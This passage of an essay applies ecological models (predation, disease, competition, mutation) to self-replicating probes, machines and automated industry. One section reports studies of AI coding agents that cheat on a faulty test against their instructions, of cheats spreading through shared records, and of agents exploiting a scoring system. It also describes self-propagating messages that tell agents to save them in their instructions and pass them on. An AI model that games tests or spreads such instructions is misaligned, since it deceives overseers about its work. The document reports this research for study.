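Forgan also released prey and predators together at one star. If predators appeared later, they would have to catch up with probes already spreading outwards. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, argues that they mostly could not, because they too would have to stop and build copies. Predators that arose to the east of the home star would not catch the westward front before it reached the edge of the Galaxy. They might block the eastward front and leave a "predator shadow", a region that the original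 probes never reach. Several outbreaks of predators could surround the original probes, but probes from other civilisations might still fill the gaps.

In Forgan's model, predators have nothing to eat except other probes. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, think this is unrealistic, because a probe that learned to eat other probes would probably still be able to mine asteroids. They add a term for growth from raw material to the predators' equation:

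dP/dt = eaNP − mP + AP.

If A is larger than m, the predators multiply even with no prey, so they do not die back when prey become scarce, and they drive the original probes to extinction. The Galaxy still fills with probes, but these are now predators. In the main example, the original probes alone would grow at a rate of 1 and the predators alone at 0.75, so predation would slow the spread only moderately. A predator that could eat only probes would limit the spread better, because its numbers would fall with its prey's.

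Chen and colleagues assume that predators can reach prey everywhere and never get full. The original probes might well survive if they could keep moving ahead of the predators, as Wiley expects.

Hunters might also be built on purpose. Ellery considers civilisations that do not know one another's intentions and meet only once. A simple game-theory argument would then favour destroying the other side first, perhaps with self-copying probes. Like human defenders, such hunters would not need to gain anything from each kill. But they would have to spread through the Galaxy themselves, so we would still have to explain why nobody has seen them.

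### Surviving one threat after another

*Fermi and Lotka* (Peacock, 2018) bases an argument about probes on Lotka's law of scientific publishing, which is unrelated to his predator-prey model. Lotka found that the share of authors who publish n papers falls roughly as 1/n². About 60% publish one paper, 15% two and only 0.6% ten. Peacock notes similar patterns in golf tournament wins and the survival of companies, and proposes that the share of species that survive n existential threats also falls as a power of n. Very few would then last long enough to be visible across the Galaxy. Peacock expects probes to face similar odds, so they could spread much more slowly than exponential growth implies.

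The main assumption is that survival resembles these other series of successes and failures, which Peacock supports with analogies but no data on species or probes. Applying this assumption to replicators is also a problem because survivors can multiply between threats. If each threat destroys half of all probes and the number of survivors doubles twice before the next one, the population doubles from one threat to the next, even though any particular probe has less than a 0.1% chance of surviving ten threats. Repeated threats can stop such a population only if they destroy probes faster than the survivors replace them, or strike nearly all the probes at once. Peacock accepts that some probes might still spread widely.

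### Defensive replicators

Freitas thinks the most important limit on microscopic replicators is people's readiness to stop them. One proposal is to fight them with other replicators. Freitas and Merkle report his conclusion that countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. They oppose banning the research because they think a ban would fail and would mainly delay responsible groups working on defences.

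Ecologists already do something similar with living things. *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions* describes biological control, the practice of introducing an invasive plant's natural enemies from its original home to try to suppress it. But released predators do not always survive. Korpimäki and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers released 159 captive-born weasels on three Finnish islands. Many soon starved or were killed by larger predators, and the release clearly affected voles on only one island.

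The Lotka–Volterra equations would apply again to defensive replicators, because they would multiply by destroying their targets. Defensive replicators that could live only on their targets would die out as the targets became rare, and a few targets might survive and multiply again. If the defenders could also live on other material, they could destroy every target, but they might then become runaway replicators themselves, like the predators in Chen and colleagues' model. The computer scientist Bill Joy objected in 2000 that a shield of this kind could attack the biosphere, much as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body.

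Defenders that could not reliably tell their targets from ordinary life might harm ordinary life more than their targets. In a model by Dickie and colleagues, a native plant and a faster-growing invader share an enemy but do not otherwise compete. The invader feeds so many enemies that the native plant collapses, while the invader grows fast enough to replace its own losses. A microscopic machine that multiplied faster than bacteria could have the same advantage over them.

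The defenders would also need to start early or multiply much faster than their targets. Suppose there is one defender for every thousand targets. If defenders double 10% faster, they need about 100 target doublings to match the targets in number, by which time the targets would have run out of material. If defenders double twice as fast, they need about ten target doublings, during which the targets still grow about a thousandfold.

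Factories could instead make defenders that cannot copy themselves and so could not multiply out of control. But their number would be fixed in advance. They would also have to be close to any outbreak when it began, because a replicator that copied itself every 100 seconds would become a thousand times as numerous in 17 minutes.

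## Disease, parasites and malware

A parasite lives at its host's expense, as a predator lives at its prey's, but one host can pass it to the next. How fast it spreads depends partly on how many hosts are within reach. William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the standard equations for this in 1927. For S individuals who can catch a disease and I who have it,

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI.

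Here β measures how easily an infected individual infects a susceptible one, and γ is the rate at which infections end, so an average infection lasts 1/γ. In this version, individuals who recover are immune.

When a disease first arrives, all N members of the population can catch it. One case then causes βN new infections per unit of time for a period of 1/γ, or

R₀ = βN/γ

in total. This is the basic reproduction number. If it is above 1, each case more than replaces itself and the disease spreads. If it is below 1, the disease dies out.

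Crowding favours disease because R₀ rises with N. Suppose R₀ is exactly 1 in a herd of 500 deer. In a herd of 400 it is 0.8, and an outbreak soon fades. In a herd of 1,000 it is 2, and about 800 of the deer eventually catch the disease. The other 200 escape because each case infects fewer deer as more of the herd becomes immune. (Some diseases depend less on crowding. A sexually transmitted infection spreads according to how many partners each animal has.)

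A disease can hold a population at a ceiling if it is deadly enough. Suppose infected hosts never recover or breed, and die at rate γ, while healthy hosts multiply at rate r and catch the disease at a rate set by the transmission coefficient β. These assumptions give Lotka and Volterra's predator-prey equations, in which the equilibrium number of healthy hosts is γ/β, however fast they breed. A disease that kills twice as fast leaves twice as many healthy hosts, because each victim has half as long to infect others.

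If a disease kills infected hosts at an extra rate α but doesn't affect their breeding, it can reduce a population's growth rate from r to no lower than r − α, even when every host is infected. It can therefore stop growth only if α is at least r, and a milder disease can only slow it.

### Viruses in the sea

Viruses infect about 10²³ marine organisms every second, most of them bacteria, according to *Assessment of Explicit Representation of Dynamic Viral Processes*. It estimates that viruses kill 10–40% of marine bacteria a day, while *Prevalence of Viral Frequency-Dependent Infection in Coastal Marine Prokaryotes* gives 20–40%. To replace a daily loss of 20%, the bacteria have to divide about every three days on average, and to replace 40%, every 33 hours.

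Some species lose fewer. *Prochlorococcus* is a photosynthetic bacterium that is extremely common in warm, nutrient-poor seas. *A single-cell polony method reveals low levels of infected Prochlorococcus* estimated, from infections detected in single cells, that viruses killed only 0.35–4.8% of these bacteria a day, even though viruses that infect them were abundant.

Most viruses can infect only a few kinds of host, so viruses that infect the most common bacteria have the most chances to spread. When one type of bacterium outgrows its competitors, viruses kill more of it, which leaves nutrients for other types. Ecologists call this "kill the winner". It can severely limit one type while reducing the total number of bacteria much less.

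### Maize with one shared weakness

Farmers often plant nearly identical crops over enormous areas. In 1970 a fungal disease called southern corn leaf blight destroyed about 16% of the American maize crop, a loss worth about $8 billion in today's money, according to *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*.

Growers produce hybrid maize seed by crossing two lines, and they have to stop one line from pollinating itself. They used to remove its pollen-bearing tassels, mostly by hand. By 1970 most seed companies had switched to plants that made no pollen because of a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which is carried outside the cell nucleus and inherited from the mother plant. Bauer explains in *The Corn Blight Problem* that southern corn leaf blight was a minor disease in the United States until about 1969, when a new race of the fungus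 that causes it adapted to this cytoplasm.

The hybrids differed in many other genes, but they shared the one component the fungus exploited, so their other differences did not protect them. Seed companies then went back to other kinds of cytoplasm, and maize production recovered from the crash, so the blight did not set a lasting limit on production.

### Diversity, immunity and sex

Suppose a parasite has an R₀ of 4 in a uniform population. If the population instead consists of five equally common types and the parasite can infect only one, each case has only a fifth as many potential victims, so R₀ falls to 0.8 and the outbreak fades. A parasite that can infect all five types still has an R₀ of 4.

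Gibson and Nguyen (2020) combined 102 studies in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* In experiments, genetic diversity reduced parasitism by about 50% in crops and 20% in other hosts. In one trial they cite, mixing rice varieties halved the damage from a fungus and made fungicides unnecessary. Surveys of wild populations showed no consistent relationship between diversity and parasitism. One possible reason is that parasites attack whichever host type is common, so a heavily infected population may become more diverse.

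Uniformity also makes epidemics less predictable. According to *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, when hosts and parasites both have little diversity, a population may consist mostly of susceptible hosts or mostly of resistant ones. A uniform population may therefore go years without a serious epidemic and then suffer a very large one.

Immunity in part of a population also protects the rest. If R₀ is 4 and three-quarters of the population is immune, each case infects only one other on average. In general, an epidemic cannot grow once the immune share exceeds 1 − 1/R₀. Births gradually add susceptible individuals, so epidemics of the same disease can return every few years.

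Sex may also help protect organisms from parasites. An organism that clones itself passes the same defences to all its offspring, so a parasite adapted to the parent can infect them all. Sexual reproduction gives each offspring a new combination of defences. According to the *Red Queen hypothesis*, this protection is a major reason sex persists despite its disadvantages. Gibson and Nguyen's experiments support one of the hypothesis's assumptions, that genetically mixed populations suffer less from parasites, but do not test the rest.

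### Parasites among computer programs

In the early 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray created a world of self-copying programs called Tierra, which he describes in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. The programs ran on a simulated computer with room for about 60,000 instructions. They competed for memory and processing time, and when memory was 80% full, the system began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors. Ray started with one program of 80 instructions, which measured its own length, reserved a space of that size and copied itself into it.

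Parasites that Ray had not designed usually appeared in Tierra within the first few million instructions executed. A single copying error could make a program measure its length as 45 instructions instead of 80. Its offspring then lacked the instructions for copying. Tierra prevented programs from overwriting one another but let them run one another's code, so a 45-instruction program could reproduce by using a neighbour's copying instructions, much as a virus uses its host cell's machinery.

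Programs that resisted these parasites later became common, and then parasites that could infect the resistant programs appeared. Other programs evolved to take over the parasites' processing time and use it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites to extinction.

When hosts became scarce, most of the 45-instruction parasites were too far from one to copy themselves, so they died off and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in Lotka–Volterra cycles. Ray also tested how a parasite affected diversity by starting with hosts of 20 different lengths. Hosts of eight lengths survived without the parasite and 15 with it, probably because it did the most harm to the most common hosts, as viruses do in the sea. Parasites changed which programs filled the memory, but the amount of memory limited the programs' total size.

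Tierra shows that self-copying machines can acquire parasites without anyone intending it, but Ray had designed Tierra to make evolution easy. Almost any random change to an ordinary computer program stops it from working, so Ray thought computer viruses and worms were unlikely to evolve as living things do. Most malware needs a human author, or perhaps now an AI.

### Malware that spreads between robots

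Von Neumann's constructor would build a parasite as readily as a copy of itself if somebody gave it the parasite's description. A factory that accepts new designs over a network has the same weakness. A machine that could follow only one fixed set of instructions would be harder to infect, but also harder to improve or repair.

Existing commercial robots may be vulnerable to malware that spreads between them. On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four models made by the Chinese company Unitree, two of them humanoid. They warned that an infected robot could find others within wireless range and take control of them without human help, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The demonstration they published restarted a robot but did not spread to others. They had first contacted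 Unitree in May, and the company had stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes.

Malware that spreads only between nearby robots would depend on crowding, much as an animal disease does. A warehouse with a hundred robots would be at greater risk than a hundred farms with one each. Malware that spreads over the internet can reach a robot on another continent, so its spread depends on how many vulnerable machines are connected.

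Common machines may also attract more attackers. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot security company, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree's robots mainly because they are affordable and easy to obtain. Criminals also have reason to study popular models, since one flaw gives them access to more machines. The most successful design in a self-replicating industry could therefore face the most malware, just as the most successful bacteria face the most viruses.

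### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

In an industry directed by AI, bad behaviour could also spread between AI systems without any malicious code. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task they could not complete, so an agent could pass the wrong test only by cheating.

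Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier work. Of the agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated.

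Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 always worked honestly. On the first problem, cheating among the other 191 agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Over the experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

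This resembles an epidemic because each new cheater exposes its neighbours, some of which cheat and expose theirs. But some of the cheating in the networks probably arose independently of the planted cheater. Eleven per cent of 191 agents is about 21, and the planted cheater had only six neighbours. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test. The team experiments are better evidence of copying because Vaid changed only what the agents saw.

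The infection was also easy to clear. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the agents cheated. In another test, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A new conversation removed most of the effect because the model itself had not changed.

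Some agents copied cheats more readily than others. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But resistance may depend on the task. Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), which used different experiments, found an earlier Claude model much more likely to copy cheats than one of OpenAI's.

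Cheating can also start without a planted example. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. One agent found a way to exploit the scoring system, and the trick spread through the agents' shared library and later through messages, though some agents objected.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied messages containing a request for an agent to save them in its permanent instructions and pass them on. If an infected agent passes on the message with probability p at each meeting, the message spreads when the agent meets more than 1/p others, which is the same threshold as an R₀ of 1. In one set of tests, agents that had saved the message in their main instructions passed it on 55% of the time, so an average of two meetings would have been enough for it to spread.

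Some of these messages kept spreading even as agents rephrased them. Ordinary language tolerates small changes much better than computer code does, so the obstacle to evolution that Ray described is weaker for these messages. For now the risk seems limited. A short warning made agents almost completely immune, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found no sign that such messages had spread very successfully on a real social network for AI agents.

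### Patching compared with immunity

Animals usually become immune one at a time, by surviving an infection or receiving a vaccine. A software company can write a patch once and send it to every machine within hours. Technicians can also disconnect infected machines, erase their software and restore it from a backup.

Suppose a factory complex has 10,000 identical robots. While nearly all are vulnerable, an infected robot infects another every two days until technicians find and clean it, which takes eight days and leaves it immune. Each infected robot therefore infects four others, so R₀ = 8/2 = 4. If a patch protects a share of the robots before the malware arrives, R₀ falls by the same share.

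| Robots patched | Reproduction number | Robots eventually infected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | about 9,800 |
| 50% | 2 | about 4,000 |
| 80% | 0.8 | about 5 for each robot infected at the start |

The company can end the outbreak by patching more than three-quarters of the robots, which brings the reproduction number below 1. If technicians found infected robots in two days instead of eight, the number would fall from 4 to 1 without any patch, and patching half the robots would then lower it to 0.5.

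But the company has to act quickly. Without a patch, the number of infected robots doubles about every two days at first, so one infected robot could lead to a thousand in about three weeks. If 100 are infected when 80% of the others receive a patch, at most about 400 more will catch the malware. If the patch takes another month to arrive, almost every robot will already have been infected.

### One update for every machine

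The channels that distribute patches can also distribute faulty updates. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The outage still halted airline services and disrupted hospitals and government agencies, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*.

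Nothing spread from one computer to another, so a reproduction number does not apply. Every machine that installed the update was exposed directly, so disconnecting affected machines from their neighbours would not have helped. Many of the computers could not start normally to download a correction, so people had to repair them by hand.

Companies can limit this risk by sending an update to a few machines first. In the factory above, if a patch were tried on 100 robots for a day, a mistake would disable those 100 instead of 10,000. But if malware were already spreading, the number of infected robots would grow by about 45% during that day, so the right delay depends on which danger is greater.

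A fleet that runs several independently written systems is safer from malware and bad updates, though it costs more to maintain. Using different brands of robot does not provide this protection if they share a security program or an AI model, just as growing different maize hybrids did not provide it when they shared one cytoplasm. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that bad behaviour might arise in many copies of an AI at the same time. If one model directed every factory, the same confusing situation could lead all of them to make the same mistake, even if they never communicated.

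### Crashes or a ceiling

Disease probably would not permanently limit the size of a self-replicating industry. To stop the growth of an industry that doubles every year, malware would have to keep destroying machines as fast as the industry built them. Most malware leaves the metal and chips intact, so technicians can restore the machine. Even if malware stopped all production for one month every year, the industry would grow by about 90% a year instead of 100%.

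A rare, large crash is more likely. If malware permanently ruined half the machines, perhaps by running their motors until they broke, the industry would lose one doubling, or a year of growth. Such crashes could still badly harm people who relied on the industry for food or power.

A single software fault could permanently disable a fully automated industry of any size. After the CrowdStrike failure, human technicians could restart the computers. In a fully automated industry, robots would do the repairs. If they ran the same software as the machines they repaired, the same fault could disable both and leave nothing able to restart them. Designers could reduce this risk by keeping some repair robots disconnected and on an older version of the software.

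Distance would isolate von Neumann probes well from one another's infections. A probe ten light years from its nearest neighbour could reject all messages, though it would then receive no patches. But every copy would inherit any flaw in the original design. If their clocks all failed after 10,000 years, for example, probes throughout the Galaxy would stop at the same time.

A microscopic replicator might have no way to receive a patch. Natural viruses could not infect it unless it used the same molecular machinery as living cells. People could try to design a parasite for it, but they would have to understand how it worked and finish before it had multiplied too far.

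## Competition for the same resources

A competitor can stop a population from growing without attacking it, by using up resources the population needs. Members of the same species usually compete hardest because they need the same things. Duckweed plants shade one another, for example, and the logistic equation's carrying capacity already accounts for this competition within a species. Another species may take some of the same light or food, and whether the two can live together depends largely on how much their needs overlap.

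### The competition equations

Lotka and Volterra extended the logistic equation to two competing species:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + αN₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + βN₁)/K₂)

K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities of the two species when each lives alone. One individual of species 2 takes up as much of species 1's carrying capacity as α individuals of species 1, and β is the equivalent measure of species 1's effect on species 2.

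Suppose species 2 is at its carrying capacity and a few members of species 1 arrive. Species 1 can increase only if αK₂ is less than K₁. In the reverse case, species 2 can increase only if βK₁ is less than K₂. The species coexist stably if both conditions hold. When the carrying capacities are equal, this requires α and β to both be below 1, which means each species limits its own growth more than its competitor's. The table shows three cases in which both carrying capacities are 1,000.

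| α | β | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both persist, with 667 of each |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | Species 1 eliminates species 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | Whichever gets far enough ahead eliminates the other |

In the top row, the two species together number 1,333, more than either could reach alone, because they use partly different resources. The growth rates r₁ and r₂ affect the final result only in the bottom row, where faster growth can give one species the lead it needs to win.

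### Gause's experiments

The Soviet biologist Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence*, tested these equations with two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria. He put 20 cells of each species in a small tube and added a fixed ration of bacteria every day. The bacteria could not multiply in the tube. Each day Gause also removed a tenth of the liquid, counted the cells in it and threw them away.

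Alone, *P. aurelia* grew at up to 1.12 a day and levelled off at 105 units of volume. *P. caudatum* grew at up to 0.79 a day and reached only 64 units on the same ration, so each unit needed 1.64 times as much food as a unit of *P. aurelia*. By the fifth day, the mixed tubes held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. Those 25 units ate as much as 41 units of *P. aurelia*, which brought the total to the equivalent of 106 units, almost exactly the 105 that the ration could support. After that, *P. aurelia* could increase only if *P. caudatum* declined, and it eventually replaced *P. caudatum* completely.

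Gause's daily removal of cells gave *P. aurelia* the advantage. Based on food use alone, the equations predict a tie, because with α at 1.64, αK₂ is 105, the same as K₁. According to the logistic equation, *P. aurelia* could replace a daily loss of a tenth of its cells when only about 9% of the tube's carrying capacity was free, but *P. caudatum* needed about 13%. *P. aurelia* therefore kept growing until too little capacity was free for *P. caudatum* to replace its losses. Gause gave a similar explanation, but could not yet calculate how quickly the replacement should happen.

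The winner also depended on the conditions. Waste from the bacteria in these tubes harmed *P. caudatum*. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, found that under other conditions *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, while *P. aurelia* tolerated waste better. Either could then have the advantage, depending on whether food or waste mattered more. *P. caudatum* could also live alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast instead of floating bacteria, according to Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*

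### Surviving on the least

When several species compete for one scarce resource, the expected winner is the one that can survive on the lowest concentration of it. Ecologists call this concentration R*.

The alga in the earlier phosphorus example had an R* of 0.22 micrograms per litre. Suppose a competitor has twice that alga's maximum growth rate, or 2 a day, but needs 10 micrograms per litre to reach half its own maximum. Both lose 10% a day to sinking and grazing. In water with 18 micrograms per litre, the competitor grows at 1.3 a day and the original alga at 0.9, so the competitor increases faster at first. But it needs 0.53 micrograms per litre to replace its losses. The original alga eventually lowers the phosphorus to 0.22, and the competitor dies out.

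A microscopic machine that copied itself every 100 seconds in rich broth could still lose to bacteria in the open ocean if it needed more dissolved iron than the bacteria left in the water. The bacteria could not starve the machine by using up iron if it needed none.

Speed matters more where resources are still plentiful, as they would be for the first von Neumann probes. In the earlier example, probes that took ten years to build a successor advanced almost twice as fast as those that took 100 years, and after 10,000 years they had reached about six times as many stars, including all those the slower probes had reached. The slower design might use each star's resources better, but the faster probes would already have taken the easiest ore.

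### Wasteful rivalry

The species in Gause's tubes used no resources just to compete, but trees grow a great deal of wood to reach above their neighbors. If every tree in a forest were half as tall, the forest would catch about as much light and need far less wood, but a single short tree among tall ones would be shaded.

Suppose two neighbouring plants share 100 units of energy from sunlight. Growing a trunk takes 15 units, and a tall plant beside a short one captures 70. The table shows how much energy a plant has left for growth and seeds.

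| | Neighbour stays short | Neighbour grows tall |
|---|---|---|
| Plant stays short | 50 | 30 |
| Plant grows tall | 55 | 35 |

Growing tall is better whatever the neighbour does, so both plants end up with 35 units when they could have had 50.

Countries that build weapons against one another are in a similar position. Two economies that could each grow at 0.80 a year by reinvesting all their output would grow at 0.60 if each spent a quarter of it on weapons. After ten years, each would have about a seventh of the industry it would have had without the weapons spending, and neither would have gained on the other.

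### One controller or several

A single controller of an AI-directed industry would have no rival to arm against. It could send scarce copper wherever it would add most to growth, and share every design improvement. If it gave its AI systems separate targets, it would still have to stop them from competing. Copying errors might also produce machines that no longer served it.

Dividing an industry between owners does not by itself slow growth. The von Neumann growth rate does not depend on an economy's size, so two half-sized economies with the right mix of industries can grow as fast as one full-sized economy. Growth slows when each economy lacks something the other has.

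In the earlier economy of machine works and power stations, the best mix was two works for every station, which allowed growth of 50% a year. Suppose one country has 100 works and 200 stations, and its rival has 400 works and 50 stations. Together they have the best mix, so with free trade they could grow by 50% a year from the start. Without trade, each would grow by only 20% a year if it kept its present mix. If each instead built only what it lacked, both would have 400 works and 200 stations after two years. Both could then grow by 50% a year, but they would have 800 works between them instead of the 1,125 they would have had with trade. That would leave them about ten months behind where trade would have put them.

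Some gaps would last longer. A country without copper deposits cannot create them, and if only one company makes a vital machine, each rival bloc may have to spend years learning to make its own. However, separate industries are less likely to share a disastrous software fault or persist with the same bad design.

### Would rivals have to reinvest everything?

People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder points out that people have little reason to reinvest more today, since extra factories would have no workers. With machine workers, an economy that reinvested half its output could double every 20 months.

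*The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that competition would push reinvestment higher. In its example, two equal countries could each grow at 0.80 a year. One reinvests everything and grows at that rate, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.40. After two years, the first economy is five times its original size and the second is 2.2 times, so the first is about twice as large as the second. On the same assumptions, the first would be 55 times as large as the second after ten years. Any country that reinvested less would therefore soon be much weaker than its rivals.

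Even without rivals, people might choose to save a lot. Binder uses a standard economic model in which saving depends on how patient people are and how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as they consume more. Common estimates imply that they would save between half and nearly all of output when growth is this fast. In Binder's example, the economy doubles every 1.2 to 2.2 years, compared with every 9 to 14 months if nobody consumes anything. A high risk of war or disaster would reduce saving, because people would be less likely to enjoy the results.

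The gap between the two countries keeps widening only because the second consumes half its output however rich it becomes. If it instead kept its consumption at the original amount, its economy would be 60% as large as its rival's after two years and would never fall below half. Its people could keep their standard of living permanently, and the country would never be more than one doubling, or about ten months, behind. If their consumption doubled every two years, the rival would eventually be about eight times as large, a lead of roughly three doublings. Consumption therefore sets a country back much less if it grows more slowly than industry.

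The argument also depends on somebody wanting all this growth. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that whoever controlled AI might spend without limit on an arms race, or on remaking the world to fit an ideology. Rivalry is therefore one reason to expect such fast growth, as well as a possible result of it.

Binder's example leaves out trade. A slow-growing country might own copper that its rival needs, and could sell it for machines. Its citizens might also buy shares in the rival's factories and grow rich while industry at home stayed small. That would work only as long as the rival respected their property.

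It also leaves out weapons. A country that reinvested all its output would build no new weapons, and its factories would be an attractive target. But reinvesting would make its economy five times as large in two years, so a government would be tempted to build factories now and weapons later. How long it could safely wait would depend on whether its neighbours could attack first. A much smaller country with nuclear weapons might still deter a larger one, so power does not always grow in proportion to industry. A war between the two largest economies could also leave a third country ahead of both.

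Binder doubts that a treaty to give up automated industry would last. If the United States and China both agreed to one, they would still have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI, and "someone would say yes". But a country with 1% of their industry, growing at 0.80 a year, would take nearly six years to catch up if they stood still. The two countries could use that time to cut off its supply of chips or resume their own growth. A treaty is therefore more vulnerable to cheating by a large country, which could double its lead every ten months.

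### People as competitors

An automated industry would also compete with people. Binder expects investors to first outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods. Later the competition might shift to land. Solar panels collect far more energy per square metre than crops do, so the owner of a machine industry could probably afford to outbid many farmers. But machines can also use deserts, where few people live, which would reduce their competition with people, much as eating yeast reduced competition for *P. bursaria*.

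People can defend their share through politics as well as money. On 3 November 2026, people in ten US states voted on 41 local measures concerning data centres. They sided against the industry on all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, four towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned all data centres. Some votes in other states were only advisory.

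Voters worried about data centres' water use, electricity use, noise and land use. An organiser in Florida told Mahoney (2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*) that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has called for a moratorium until legislators can pass restrictions, and that its senator-elect, James Talarico, wants to end a tax exemption for data centres.

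One objection is that developers will build somewhere else. *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) describes a case in Boulder City, Nevada. In May 2026 the city's planning commission voted 6 to 1 against advancing a proposed data centre on city land. In June the federal government approved the project on public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city. West Virginia has exempted certain data centres from local rules altogether. Binder expects automated industry to relocate in the same way, with another state earning the profits if one bans the robots.

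Town votes seem more likely to move data centres than to stop them, but state bans could matter more. Kump cites an estimate that about 40% of planned US data-centre capacity is in states whose newly elected governors have promised to stop or pause construction. Even so, if the industry doubled every year, permanently losing 40% of its sites would set it back only about nine months, provided it could expand freely on the rest.

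Opposition might also grow with the industry, since every new data centre gives more people a reason to object. Opposition would then be density-dependent and could limit the industry's size. Ohio and Illinois each have more than 200 data centres, and together they had 28 of the 41 measures. Support for a local data centre was highest in Wyoming, West Virginia, Louisiana and Mississippi. This is weak evidence that opposition grows with the industry, because states also differ in wealth and in how easily residents can put a question on the ballot.

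It is less clear whether such opposition could restrain a fully automated industry. Binder notes that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. A government that got its income and its army from machines could ignore a vote more easily. Limits meant to last may therefore have to be in place before the industry can do without people.

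### When competition slows total growth

Competition determines which replicators grow without reducing total growth if the winner can use whatever the loser gives up and neither uses many resources competing. In Gause's tubes, the two species together had a volume of about 90 units on the fifth day, while *P. aurelia* alone could reach 105 on the same food, so the total could still rise as *P. aurelia* replaced the less efficient species.

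Weapons, trade barriers and blocked sites slow growth, but rivalry can speed it up by discouraging consumption. Suppose a single controller with no rivals let people consume half of all output and reinvested the rest, so that its economy grew at 0.40 a year. Two rivals that each spent 10% of output on consumption and 25% on weapons would grow at 0.52. Wars that destroyed half of everything every five years would lower their average to 0.38, slightly below the single controller's rate. Without war, the rivals would reach the limits on land and waste heat sooner than the single controller, and neither would want to stop growing first.

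## Copying errors and mutation load

A population with plenty of food and no enemies can still decline if its members make enough errors when copying themselves. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and each generation adds new ones to those it inherits. Natural selection removes some of them, because individuals with more harmful mutations leave fewer offspring. Biologists call the remaining loss of average fitness the *mutation load*.

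Suppose each copy picks up U new harmful mutations on average, at random. The share of copies with no new mutations is then e⁻ᵁ. Let p be the share of the population that has no harmful mutations at all, w₀ the number of offspring each of these individuals leaves, and w the average for the whole population. In the next generation the mutation-free share is

p × (w₀/w) × e⁻ᵁ.

When mutation and selection balance, the population's mean fitness is w = w₀e⁻ᵁ, where w₀ is the fitness of an individual with no harmful mutations and U is the average number of new harmful mutations per offspring. The load therefore depends on how often harmful mutations occur, not on how much harm each one does. A mild mutation does less damage per generation than a severe one, but it stays in the population longer.

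If a mutation-free individual can leave R offspring, the population shrinks when Re⁻ᵁ is below 1.

| Harmful mutations per copy (U) | Average fitness, compared with no mutations | Offspring needed to avoid decline (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 5% | 20 |
| 7 | 0.1% | 1,100 |

A bacterium that divides in two could withstand at most 0.69 harmful mutations per copy. *E. coli* is far below that limit, since only about one copy in several hundred has any new mutation.

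### Muller's ratchet

If individuals acquire an average of U new harmful mutations per generation, and each mutation lowers fitness by a fraction s, then about e^(−U/s) of the population has no harmful mutations. With U at 0.1 and s at 0.01, that is 45 individuals in a million. Chance could easily eliminate all 45, and an asexual population would struggle to replace them, because a new mutation would have to reverse an old one exactly. The best remaining individuals would have one harmful mutation each, and in time chance would eliminate them too. This process is called *Muller's ratchet*, after the geneticist Hermann Muller. Sex can reverse it, because two parents with different mutations can have offspring with neither.

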